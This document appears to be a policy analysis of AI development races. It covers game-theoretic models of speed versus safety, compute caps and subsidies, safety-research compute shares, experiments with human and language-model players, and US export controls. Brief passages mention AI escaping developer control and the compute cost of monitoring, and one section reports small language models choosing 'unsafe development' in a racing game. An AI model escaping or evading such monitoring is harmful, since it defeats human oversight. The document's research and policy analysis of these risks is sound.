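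Competition also gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may support industry-wide rules because those rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. An executive who calls for a limit while continuing to race may therefore be sincere.

But limiting resources can backfire in this model. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few enough companies, it can also make AGI safer, because they put some of the extra resources into safety, but with too many companies it makes AGI more dangerous. Taking compute away from a few large companies could therefore slow them down but make the AGI they eventually build more dangerous. According to UChicago Harris, the researchers suggest combining fewer competitors with support that gives them room to work on safety.

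### When slowing a race does harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model in which a rule against haste sometimes leaves developers worse off. The model pairs up developers, each of whom either takes safety precautions or skips them. Skipping precautions makes a developer faster by a factor s but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever approach has been more successful.

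Suppose the prize is large and close, and skipping precautions makes a developer s times as fast, where s is 1.5. Two safe developers share the prize equally. Two unsafe developers also share it equally and get it 1.5 times as fast, but each keeps its half only if it avoids a setback. Both would do better by being safe if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, or about 33 percent.

Developers may still choose to be unsafe, because an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the whole prize. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. If it is safe, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of 0.5. If it is unsafe, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, for a total of 1.5. It also gets these prizes 1.5 times as fast, which raises the total to 2.25 before allowing for setbacks.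 Safety therefore spreads only if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed advantage of 1.5, or about 78 percent.

When the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, developers skip precautions even though they would all do better by taking them, so a rule helps. Above 78 percent, the danger is enough to make them take precautions without a rule. Below 33 percent, they gain more from speed than they lose from setbacks, so a rule that slows them makes them worse off.

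Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which weakens this last result as an argument against limiting AI. They found the same thresholds when one developer's setback also hurts the others in the race, but if a disaster could kill people outside the race, there would be reason to slow down at a much lower risk.

The length of the race also matters. With a 60 percent chance of a setback, unsafe developers dominated short races and safe ones dominated sufficiently long races. In a long race, developers care more about what they earn at each step than about a distant prize. A limit that made the race much longer could therefore reduce haste even if the prize stayed the same size, though this would depend on developers expecting the limit to last.

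*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies a later version of the model, in which safe developers can slow an unsafe rival but also slow themselves somewhat. When the prize was large and the punishment was strong enough to stop both developers, safe development prevailed throughout the range where a rule helps. But punishment could also hold developers back when speed would have been better for the group. Rewarding safe developers by helping them move faster avoided this problem in several of the cases studied.

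### What a limit would have to change

A cap that only slows research restrains developers without reducing the pressure on them, because it changes nothing in Gan's formula. If Alder and its two rivals all had half as many chips, they would all finish later, but a month's head start would improve Alder's chance of winning as much as before.

Such a cap could still make a catastrophe much less likely, but companies would have a strong reason to cheat. With Gan's numbers, if all three companies were held to the best common pace, one that secretly arrived a month earlier would gain 2.75 percent, which is 33 times the roughly 0.08 percent it would lose from the danger it added.

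A limit reduces the pressure itself only if it makes k or p smaller. It could reduce k by making a head start less useful, for example by requiring all companies to release on the same date or publish their findings immediately. It could reduce p by making the prize smaller compared with what every surviving company gets. Halving either one reduces the racing hurdle from 8.3 to 4.5 percent and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent.

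Reducing r, which reflects investors' impatience, would also help, but limits on AI have little obvious effect on it. If investors became more impatient, companies would want to go faster even under a common rule, because the hurdle under that rule is r.

Under liability, Alder would still gain 2.75 percent by arriving a month earlier, but it would have to weigh more of the danger against that gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed private liability can deter companies from deploying unsafe AGI, even when the worst outcome is extinction. The companies would have to expect to pay before an extinction, since nobody could collect damages afterward.

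Requiring more safety research does not reduce the pressure either. If all three of Gan's companies must spend 25 percent of their compute on safety, they put all the rest into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, but adding a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4 percent.

Whether a limit reduces k depends partly on how readily customers switch systems. If most would switch to the best system within weeks, a month's head start would be worth little even without a limit. If they tend to stay with the first good system they adopt, a company that is still a month ahead under the limit keeps most of its reason to hurry.

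## What scarcer or dearer compute does to safety spending

A limit on compute can affect how developers divide their chips even if it doesn't change the reward for speed. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) conclude that the effect of more expensive compute on safety depends on how much harder a system is to keep safe as it becomes stronger.

### When dearer compute makes AI safer

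In the model, Alder and Birch each buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises the chance of winning a fixed prize. If Alder's performance is twice Birch's, Alder wins two-thirds of the time. If either causes a disaster, neither gets the prize, and both may suffer further losses.

Two equations describe what the compute produces:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

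safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

"Safety" here means the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster. Odds of 1 are a 50 percent chance, and odds of 9 are a 90 percent chance. The symbols have these meanings:

- β is how strongly performance responds to compute. If β is 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double performance.
- α is how strongly safety responds to compute, on the same scale.
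- θ is the safety-performance trade-off. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer adds safety compute. If θ is 2, it cuts them to a quarter.
- A and B are how productive a developer is at safety and at performance.

θ can also be zero or negative, which would mean that stronger systems are no harder to make safe, or are easier. Jensen and colleagues suggest self-driving cars as a possible example, because few people would buy one that was not both capable and safe.

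Putting the first equation into the second gives:

safety = constant × (compute for safety)^α ÷ (compute for performance)^(θβ)

If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When compute shrinks, c is less than 1, so the odds improve only if θβ is greater than α. For identical rivals, a higher compute price therefore makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

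Suppose α and β are both 0.5, which puts the threshold at 1, and Alder halves all its compute without changing the split. Halving safety compute multiplies its odds of safety by 0.71, and halving performance compute multiplies its performance by 0.71. If θ is 2, the weaker system is twice as easy to keep safe, so the odds of safety rise to 1.41 times their old level. If θ is 0.5, the weaker system is only 1.19 times as easy to keep safe, which does not make up for the lost safety work.

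| θ | Odds of safety multiplied by | Chance of no disaster, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 59% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 46% |

These chances are for one developer. If Birch is in the same position and the two risks are independent, the chance that neither causes a disaster starts at 25 percent. It rises to 34 percent if θ is 2 and falls to 21 percent if θ is 0.5.

### The safety share can mislead

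Developers in the model also change how they split compute between safety and performance when the price of compute changes. A developer that has become safer gains less from further safety work, so it moves some compute to performance. This makes the change in safety smaller but does not reverse it.

The next table comes from solving the equations for two identical developers, with α and β still at 0.5. Each starts with a 90 percent chance of not causing a disaster, and if there is a disaster, they lose only the prize. The price of compute then doubles.

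| | θ = 2 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no disaster, before | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of no disaster, after | 91.4% | 88.8% |
| Share of compute spent on safety, before | 25% | 18% |
| Share of compute spent on safety, after | 21% | 20% |

In both cases the safety share moves in the opposite direction from safety. A regulator that watched only the share would conclude that a helpful price rise had done harm, or that a harmful one had helped.

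In this model, a cap on chips has the same effect as a price rise that leads both developers to buy the capped number. As in Gan's racing model, neither the cap nor the price rise changes the contest between developers. Scarcer compute therefore restrains identical developers without reducing the pressure on them, even when it makes them safer.

### Changing the price for one developer

Cheaper compute for a single developer can reduce the pressure to deploy unsafe systems. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make the probability of a disaster arbitrarily small, provided that the developers would lose something beyond the prize in a disaster. Rivals become practically unable to compete, so the subsidized developer can stop worrying about performance and use its cheap compute for safety.

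A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. Unless θ is low, the developer uses much of the extra compute to get ahead, and its system becomes more dangerous. The rival may also cut corners to keep up. A government that runs out of money halfway through a subsidy program could therefore do more harm than one that never started.

The best subsidy also depends on who receives it. In one set of cases, one developer gets twice as much performance as the other from the same compute, and the subsidy halves the price. Subsidizing only the more productive developer is best when the trade-off is moderately strong, because a longer lead lets that developer spend more on safety, but subsidizing nobody is best when the trade-off is very strong.

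Helping the more careful developer can also backfire. Suppose Alder expects a disaster to do it twice as much harm as Birch expects for itself. In many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues tried, subsidizing Birch was safer than subsidizing Alder, because Birch would give up a lot of safety to keep up with a subsidized Alder, while Alder would give up little if Birch were subsidized. The result can change if the developers disagree about how hard safety is. When only the winner can cause a disaster and Birch thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidizing Alder is better.

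Export controls, which make chips scarcer in some countries than in others, are a real case of unequal access.

### What the model leaves out

The equations above show why the result about a common price holds, but the results about subsidies have weaker support. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model algebraically, so they computed the outcome for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held in all of them. They call their claims robust observations about the model rather than strict mathematical results.

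Developers in the model choose once, simultaneously, and cannot enter or leave the race. In a real market, expensive compute might drive out small developers, and fewer rivals could mean less pressure to rush. The model also assumes a fixed prize, so better performance only helps a developer beat its rival. If developers also wanted stronger AI for its own sake, even a very large subsidy might not bring the risk of disaster arbitrarily close to zero.

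The model also omits calendar time, and a shortage of chips gives safety researchers more time to work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single developer over the same 18-month takeoff period as the racing model. Safety learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not on the amount. If the developer had half as many chips throughout and divided them in the same way, takeoff would last about 22 months. The four extra months of learning would make the final system about 30 percent less dangerous, although people would live with each earlier system for longer.

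That gain depends on a safety team learning just as fast with half the chips. Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because staff learn by studying models already in use. If the speed of the other half were proportional to the square root of the team's compute, the final system would be only about 7 percent less dangerous.

### How strong the trade-off is today

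Nobody knows θ for current AI systems. Estimating it requires knowing how the chance of a disaster changes with performance and with safety work. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces that chance. Amodei thinks better models let safety researchers do much more than they could a few years ago, but this does not give a value for α.

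Jensen and colleagues think a significant trade-off is probably more likely, but they also mention contrary evidence. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew. If safety keeps pace with performance, cheaper compute could make AI safer. The finding is weak evidence about disasters, though, because a model that gives harmless answers in conversation may still be dangerous when it runs thousands of experiments without supervision.

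θ may also differ between kinds of safety work. If monitoring always took about 20 percent as much compute as the work being monitored, as OpenAI estimates for its own, a developer with half the compute could monitor half the work equally well, and the shortage would make little difference. Some tests may cost about the same for a weak model as for a strong one. A shortage would make those harder to afford without making them less necessary. Understanding a system's goals may become much harder as the system becomes more capable, and in that case a shortage that kept systems weaker would help.

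A limit on compute could therefore improve one kind of safety and worsen another. It is most likely to help with dangers that grow quickly with capability, such as a system escaping its developer's control, but those are also the dangers we have the least data on.

### How developers divide their compute

Company accounts and leaks show roughly how AI developers split their compute between customers and research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between the two in 2025. Research had a larger share in 2024, about three-quarters of spending, according to an earlier Epoch AI estimate that Gan cites. Epoch AI also compiled spending in dollars for Anthropic, from press reports, and for MiniMax and Z.ai, from stock market filings.

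| Developer | Period | Research and training | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

According to newer figures from Anthropic's filing to go public, reported by Gan, paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

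Safety research gets a small part of Anthropic's compute. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6 percent of the company's research compute went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. For research that AI carried out, the figure was 12 percent. Anthropic called these figures conservative because when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. If research took 73 percent of all Anthropic's compute, safety research would have received about 4 percent of the total.

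This is far below what some have asked for or promised. The AI Futures Project's proposal would require 25 percent of all compute. Gan recalls that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence. But compute is an imperfect measure of effort, since a team of good researchers could do important work with few chips. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

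### Which work gives way

Suppose Alder has 100,000 chips, with 50,000 in capability research, 5,000 in safety research and 45,000 serving customers, and a new limit takes away 20,000. Closing the whole safety program would free only 5,000, so at least 15,000 would have to come from customers or capability research. Alder might cut safety as well, but it wouldn't have to.

Anthropic already has less compute than it could use, and customers have borne some of the shortage. In the filing Gan quotes, the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. It also calls itself "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that Anthropic sells less than customers would buy in order to keep compute for research, partly to stay ahead of its rivals. If other developers do the same, a modest limit on total compute might slow their sales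 before it affected the race between them.

It is harder to tell whether safety research would also lose compute. Anthropic's figure covers one week, so it cannot show how the share changes when chips become scarce. The company plans to publish such figures regularly. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says Anthropic would expect the figures to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace.

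Tests before release are different because they often require time more than chips. METR complained that it had too little time to test o3 and used only simple tools, not that it lacked chips. If a test uses few chips but delays a launch by a month, doubling the price of chips hardly changes what the test costs. Alder would still lose the $400 million from waiting until July. A compute limit would reduce that loss only if it made launching a month earlier less valuable.

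### Taking compute from customers or from research

A government could require a developer to do more safety research without providing the compute for it. Gan compares taking that compute from capability research with taking it from customers. As in the racing model, the developer starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research and 5 percent in safety, and the assumed chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. The other 45 percent of the compute serves customers. The government allows customers to lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period.

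If the compute is taken from customer services, the safety share can rise to 14.8 percent. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 58 percent without delaying any new capability. Doing more of the safety work early lowers the chance further, to 51 percent, with the same loss of services, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger.

Moving a unit of compute to safety reduces the danger by 25 percent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers, because safety researchers have longer to work before each stronger system arrives. But taking it from research makes customers wait longer for better models, and they may also wait longer for the chips that research will no longer need when the takeoff period ends. If those chips could serve customers immediately, customers would lose 68 percent more from taking a unit from research than from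 giving it up directly, so they should provide the extra safety compute. If the chips could not serve customers, customers would lose about 6 percent less from taking the unit from research, and research should provide some of the extra compute.

When more than about 64 percent of compute goes to research, research is the better place to take compute from in either case, because losing one more percentage point delays progress less. Anthropic's 73 percent is above that level, although the figure includes free users and internal use. Which source is better also depends on how quickly extra services lose value to customers, which Gan assumes rather than measures.

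This advice is for a regulator, and the developer in the model has no rivals. A company in a race has a reason to do the opposite and protect capability research, even when it would lose less by taking the compute from research. A rule that only set a minimum for safety would let the company take that compute from customers without slowing its capability research.

The company could also choose safety work that makes its models stronger. When Gan's regulator has to set fixed shares without knowing how safety research works, that lack of knowledge raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points if safety work does not advance capability, but by as much as 5.9 points if it might. An auditor would therefore need to know what the safety compute produced as well as how much the company used. Anthropic relied on best-effort labels for its estimate of 6 percent, and said in its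 filing that it plans and assesses compute as a whole rather than by individual workload.

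## What happens when a limit narrows or widens a lead

Limits rarely affect every developer equally. Suppose Alder has 100,000 chips, Birch has 50,000, and a new law caps each company at 60,000. Alder loses 40,000 chips and Birch loses none, so Alder goes from having twice as many chips as Birch to a fifth more. The law slows the most advanced developer, but it also gives Birch a better chance of winning, and either company may respond by cutting safety work.

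A proportional cut might not have this effect. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of capability, halving everyone's chips leaves the gap between Alder and Birch unchanged. A fixed cap removes whatever part of the lead came from having more chips.

### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. In the version most relevant to a visible lead, every team knows how capable the others are.

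A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 minus its "enmity" toward that rival. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose Alder's capability is 0.7, Birch's is 0.4, and enmity is 0.5. We can find Alder's best choice by working out when Birch would try to overtake Alder.

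1. If Alder chooses a safety level of 0.7, Birch can win by choosing a level just under 0.4. Birch would then have almost a 40 percent chance of a prize worth 1, for an expected value of about 0.4. Letting Alder win would give Birch a 70 percent chance of 0.5, which is worth 0.35. Birch therefore rushes.

2. If Alder chooses 0.6, Birch has to go just under 0.3 to win, which is worth about 0.3. Letting Alder win is also worth 0.3, so Birch has nothing to gain by rushing.

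3. Alder gains nothing by being less safe than this, because it already wins. It therefore chooses 0.6, and the chance of a disaster is 40 percent.

In general, Birch rushes if Alder's safety minus Alder's lead is greater than Alder's safety times (1 − enmity). Rearranging this gives the highest level of safety that Alder can afford:

safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Now suppose a cap reduces Alder's capability to 0.5 and leaves Birch at 0.4. Alder's lead falls from 0.3 to 0.1, its safety falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the chance of a disaster doubles to 80 percent. The cap increases the pressure on Alder even though it slows Alder down.

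The same formula gives the average risk when we don't know how far apart the teams will be. Suppose three teams each have a random capability between 0 and 1. Three random points divide a line into four parts that are equally long on average, so the average lead is 0.25. With an enmity of 1, the winner's average safety is also 0.25, so the average chance of a disaster is 75 percent. If capabilities range only from 0 to 0.25, the average lead is 0.0625 and the risk rises to about 94 percent.

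This agrees with the general formula that Armstrong and colleagues derive, which holds as long as the range is no wider than the enmity:

risk = 1 − range ÷ (enmity × (number of teams + 1))

They give a longer formula for wider ranges. The two produce these results for three teams:

| Range of capabilities | Risk if enmity is 1 | Risk if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 75% | 53% |
| 0 to 0.25 | 94% | 88% |

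Less hostile rivals make the race safer in both rows, but they help much less when the teams are close together. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, because the top two of five are usually closer together than the top two of three. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and the full range, the risk is 83 percent.

A government could offset a shorter lead by making it less bad to lose the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the same model a pledge that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and all the companies value those causes as much as their own success, enmity falls by half. After the cap, Alder could then choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. The pledge reduces the pressure itself because Birch has less to gain by overtaking Alder.

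### If weaker systems do less damage

The model treats every disaster as equally bad, however capable the system that caused it. This matters for judging a cap because a cap that narrows the gap between companies may also keep their systems weaker, and a weaker system might cause a serious accident rather than a catastrophe.

The rise from 75 to 94 percent makes a disaster 1.25 times as likely. If the cap also made each disaster more than 20 percent less damaging, the expected damage would fall. A cap could therefore increase the pressure to rush and still do more good than harm.

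But milder disasters also give companies less reason to be careful. Suppose Alder leads by 0.45 and losing to a rival is half as bad as a disaster, so Alder chooses a safety level of 0.9. If disasters become half as bad, losing is as bad as a disaster, and Alder lowers its safety level to 0.45. The chance of a disaster rises from 10 to 55 percent, so the expected damage nearly triples even though each disaster does half as much harm.

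If Alder's lead had been only 0.1, the chance of a disaster would have risen from 80 to 90 percent, but the expected damage would have fallen by almost half. So weaker systems help most in a race that was already close and reckless. They can do harm if they remove the fear that kept a leader with a large lead careful.

This depends on companies losing less when the public loses less. Bova and colleagues point out that society might eventually recover from a disaster that did irreparable damage to critical infrastructure, but that such a disaster could still lead to a complete ban on the technology. Companies would then lose everything, so they would have as much reason to be careful as before, even though the public would suffer less.

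### When the developer behind is the danger

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead always improves safety, because the most capable team wins and the team behind never deploys anything. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about competing states, the side that is behind can deploy too, and a tie is sometimes safer than a lead.

Each of the two states has one of three levels of knowledge and may advance to the next level over time. A state can deploy the most capable version of a technology it can build, or a less capable version that it understands better. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster. In one example, a state that deploys the most capable version it can build has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, compared with 1 percent if it deploys the version one step below.

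Suppose Alder and Birch are in this position, with Alder at level two and Birch at level one. If Birch deploys, it has to do so at the limit of its knowledge and accept the 11 percent risk. If it catches up first, it can deploy an equally capable system at a risk of 1 percent. Catching up therefore makes Birch safer only if it would have deployed anyway.

Whether Birch would have done so depends on how bad it considers losing. To simplify, suppose Birch is sure to lose if it waits and has a 30 percent chance of winning if it deploys now. On a scale of harm where winning is 0, it rates losing at 80 and a disaster at 100. The chance of winning reduces its expected harm by 24 points (30 percent of 80). The 11 percent chance of a disaster instead of a loss adds only 2.2 points (11 percent of 20), so Birch deploys. If it rated losing at only 10 and had a 10 percent chance of winning, deploying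 would reduce its expected harm by 1 point and add 9.9 (11 percent of 90), so it would wait.

Birch is therefore most dangerous when it is bitterly opposed to Alder and close enough to have a real chance of winning. If it is too far behind to win by skimping on safety, it tends not to skimp, and the shared risk is often at its lowest. The leader may also become less careful when it sees a rival about to gamble, because winning first would end the race before the rival causes a disaster.

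A cap that narrows a very long lead could therefore move a race out of its safest state, by giving the developer behind a chance it didn't have before. Narrowing the lead further might make the race safer again. A government would need to know which effect to expect, and Stafford and colleagues advise against treating their results as a general reason to widen or narrow leads. They think reducing enmity may work better, and in their model it never increases the risk.

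A long lead may also persuade only the leader to hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modeled two countries that can each pause or keep racing toward superintelligence with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the countries are nearly level, both race unless they think a catastrophe would be bad enough to outweigh the prize. When one is well ahead, it may pause because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway. The country behind may then keep racing, because the pause gives it a chance to overtake.

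Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In their model, states cut safety drastically when they discover they are close and compete less when they discover they are far apart.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, even the smallest advantage decides the race. The size of a lead matters much less in Gan's racing model. There, the better odds from arriving a month earlier raise a company's expected reward by 2.5 percent if it is level with two rivals, and by 2.1 percent if it is a year ahead. A cap that erased the whole lead would therefore increase the leader's gain from hurrying by only about a fifth. Narrowing a lead is dangerous in both models, but the figures of 75 and 94 percent come from Armstrong and colleagues' model, where closeness matters more.

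### What people did when they fell behind

An experiment can show whether people behave as these models assume. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Their main analysis covers the 2,888 choices that 338 of these people, in 172 pairs, made after the first round.

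Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points. If both chose safe development, each earned 1 point, and if both chose unsafe development, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe development, it earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 points, worth £2.

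The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback depended on how often the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent in the three versions of the experiment. Participants chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent.

The data supported neither of the two predictions Domingos and Han registered in advance. Participants acted no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their attitudes to risk in a separate gambling task did not predict how they played. The researchers then looked at how choices depended on the state of the race, so the finding about falling behind is exploratory.

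The evidence that a larger lead encourages safety is also fragile. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each step of lead reduced a participant's odds of choosing unsafe development by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the participant's first choice (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just been unsafe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

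It is hard to measure how a lead affects behavior, partly because unsafe players move faster, so a player who is ahead has often been reckless. Winners chose unsafe development more often than losers did. A better test would give randomly chosen participants a head start and compare them with participants who started level.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that people copy a rival's unsafe choices. Participants whose opponent had just made an unsafe choice had roughly twice the odds of making one in the next round. If developers behave the same way, a limit that prevents the first unsafe release may matter more than one that narrows or widens a lead.

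None of the versions included a cap or any other rule that changed the gap between players. What players stood to lose also differed from the models, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and only if that player had won or tied. A player far behind could therefore be unsafe at no risk unless they caught up, whereas a developer that causes a catastrophe would suffer along with everyone else.

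Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with language models in place of people and found no common pattern. In the first five rounds of two-player races, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 percent of the time, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 percent and people 56 percent.

They also ran races with three to five players, using two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the pattern reversed, and the model made unsafe choices 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about 85 percent of the time whatever its position, unless the prompt described the executive's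 attitude to risk.

The models may not always have known whether they were ahead or behind. In a separate check by Pham and colleagues, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the game's rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The repeat therefore doesn't confirm that falling behind causes recklessness, and it is only weak evidence against that claim.

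### Chip controls on one side of a race

American export controls restrict which AI chips Chinese developers can buy but don't restrict American developers, so supporters expect them to widen the American lead. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits the controls, along with American and allied innovation, for what it calls a substantial lead in compute. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially from the controls.

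In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Amodei argued that a lead could make AI safer. If the United States and China are level at every stage, he said, each has strong economic and military reasons to keep going. If the United States is two years ahead, it might spend six months making its systems safe and still finish first. It could also stay ahead by developing AI faster, but this would leave less time for care. Holding China back would lengthen the lead without reducing the time for care.

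Opponents of American AI laws argue that China would jump ahead if American companies slowed down, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". On this view, export controls give the United States room to limit its own companies by protecting its lead.

That second step is essential because companies in the leading country also compete with each other. Suppose Alder and Birch are both American, Birch is one month behind Alder, and Cedar, a Chinese developer, is a year behind. Export controls then put Cedar two years behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, Alder's safety depends only on its lead over the second-best team, which is Birch, so the controls don't change it. Alder can use its longer lead over Cedar only if a common rule slows Birch as well. Amodei argues that one law can bind all the American companies, while no similar authority can bind both the United States and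 China.

By June 2026, Amodei listed export controls among measures that keep future options open but "are not enough".

#### How long the lead lasts

Figures from the interview allow a rough estimate of how long a shortage of chips delays a developer. Amodei thought the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. On that basis, a developer with a quarter of the compute can train the same model one year later, and a developer with a sixteenth two years later. He cited an estimate that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, had about 50,000 chips, and thought controls could stop a company like it from getting a million. With a twentieth of the chips, it would be a little more than two years behind, if compute were the only thing that mattered.

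A follower can also learn from what the leader has already built. There were reports that DeepSeek had trained its model on the outputs of an OpenAI model, a practice called distillation. Amodei would not say whether he believed the reports.

Critics reply that Chinese developers learn to use chips more efficiently when chips are scarce. The first controls, in 2022, restricted chips that had both high computing power and fast data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which exchanged data more slowly and so stayed within the rules. Developers could train models in ways that got around this weakness, and many H800s reached China before the United States closed the loophole in 2023. Amodei said DeepSeek reportedly also had about 10,000 H100s, Nvidia's standard chip in the United States, and must have smuggled them in or obtained them through another country.

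DeepSeek's low costs are weaker evidence for this reply than they first appear. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei accepted that the company had come close to the best American models in some respects, and at lower cost. But he told ChinaTalk that its costs were roughly where the existing trend would have put them. If so, the controls may not have made DeepSeek more efficient.

A more efficient method also shortens the lead only while the leader doesn't have it. If DeepSeek doubled its efficiency and kept the method secret, it would gain about six months at a rate of fourfold a year. If it published the method, American companies could use it on many more chips, and the gap might not shrink.

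Controls can also create a competitor to the companies that make the chips. Nvidia argues that the fewer chips it sells in China, the more customers the Chinese manufacturer Huawei will have. Stafford and colleagues likewise describe heavy Chinese state investment in domestic chip production. Amodei agreed that Chinese chips would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but thought this would be too late to matter because he expected the critical period between 2026 and 2030. If he is wrong about the dates, the controls will have widened the lead at first but helped to end it before the critical period.

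Renting chips to Chinese companies would preserve more influence than selling them. Amodei noted that an American cloud provider can cut off access immediately, whereas a company that owns enough chips can keep training new models. A developer can still keep a model it trains on rented chips, so he thought large-scale renting would have to stop eventually, although it worried him less for now.

#### Haste and distrust

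Controls could make Chinese developers less careful if the controls leave those developers behind but still able to win. In 2025 Amodei counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company that could build models at or near the frontier. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a follower with no hope of winning gives up, but a competitor this close still has a chance. Such a competitor is the most likely to take risks with safety if its government also regards an American victory as a disaster. Controls that partly work could then be more dangerous than controls that work completely, much as a small compute subsidy can be more dangerous than a large one. This is a prediction from a model, and testing it would require evidence of how Chinese developers changed their safety work as chips became scarcer.

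The country in front may not use its lead carefully either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "saviour premium", the extra reason a developer has to deploy first if it thinks its rival is more dangerous. Suppose an American developer believes its own system has a 10 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a Chinese rival's system has a 30 percent chance. Deploying first would then be worth an extra $20 billion to it, the difference in expected damage. The premium grows with the size of the disaster the developer fears. With a two-year lead, the developer can wait and still deploy first, but as the rival gets closer, the premium becomes another reason to rush.

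Export controls may also increase hostility. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticizes Amodei for imagining cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that uses export controls to separate itself from autocracies. If the controls convince China that the United States wants to dominate it, China will have more reason to take risks to avoid losing.

If export controls widen a lead but also increase enmity, the two effects on safety could cancel out. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 0.5 can maintain a safety level of 0.4. If the controls double both the lead and the enmity, to 0.4 and 1, the safety level is still 0.4. The controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than the enmity.

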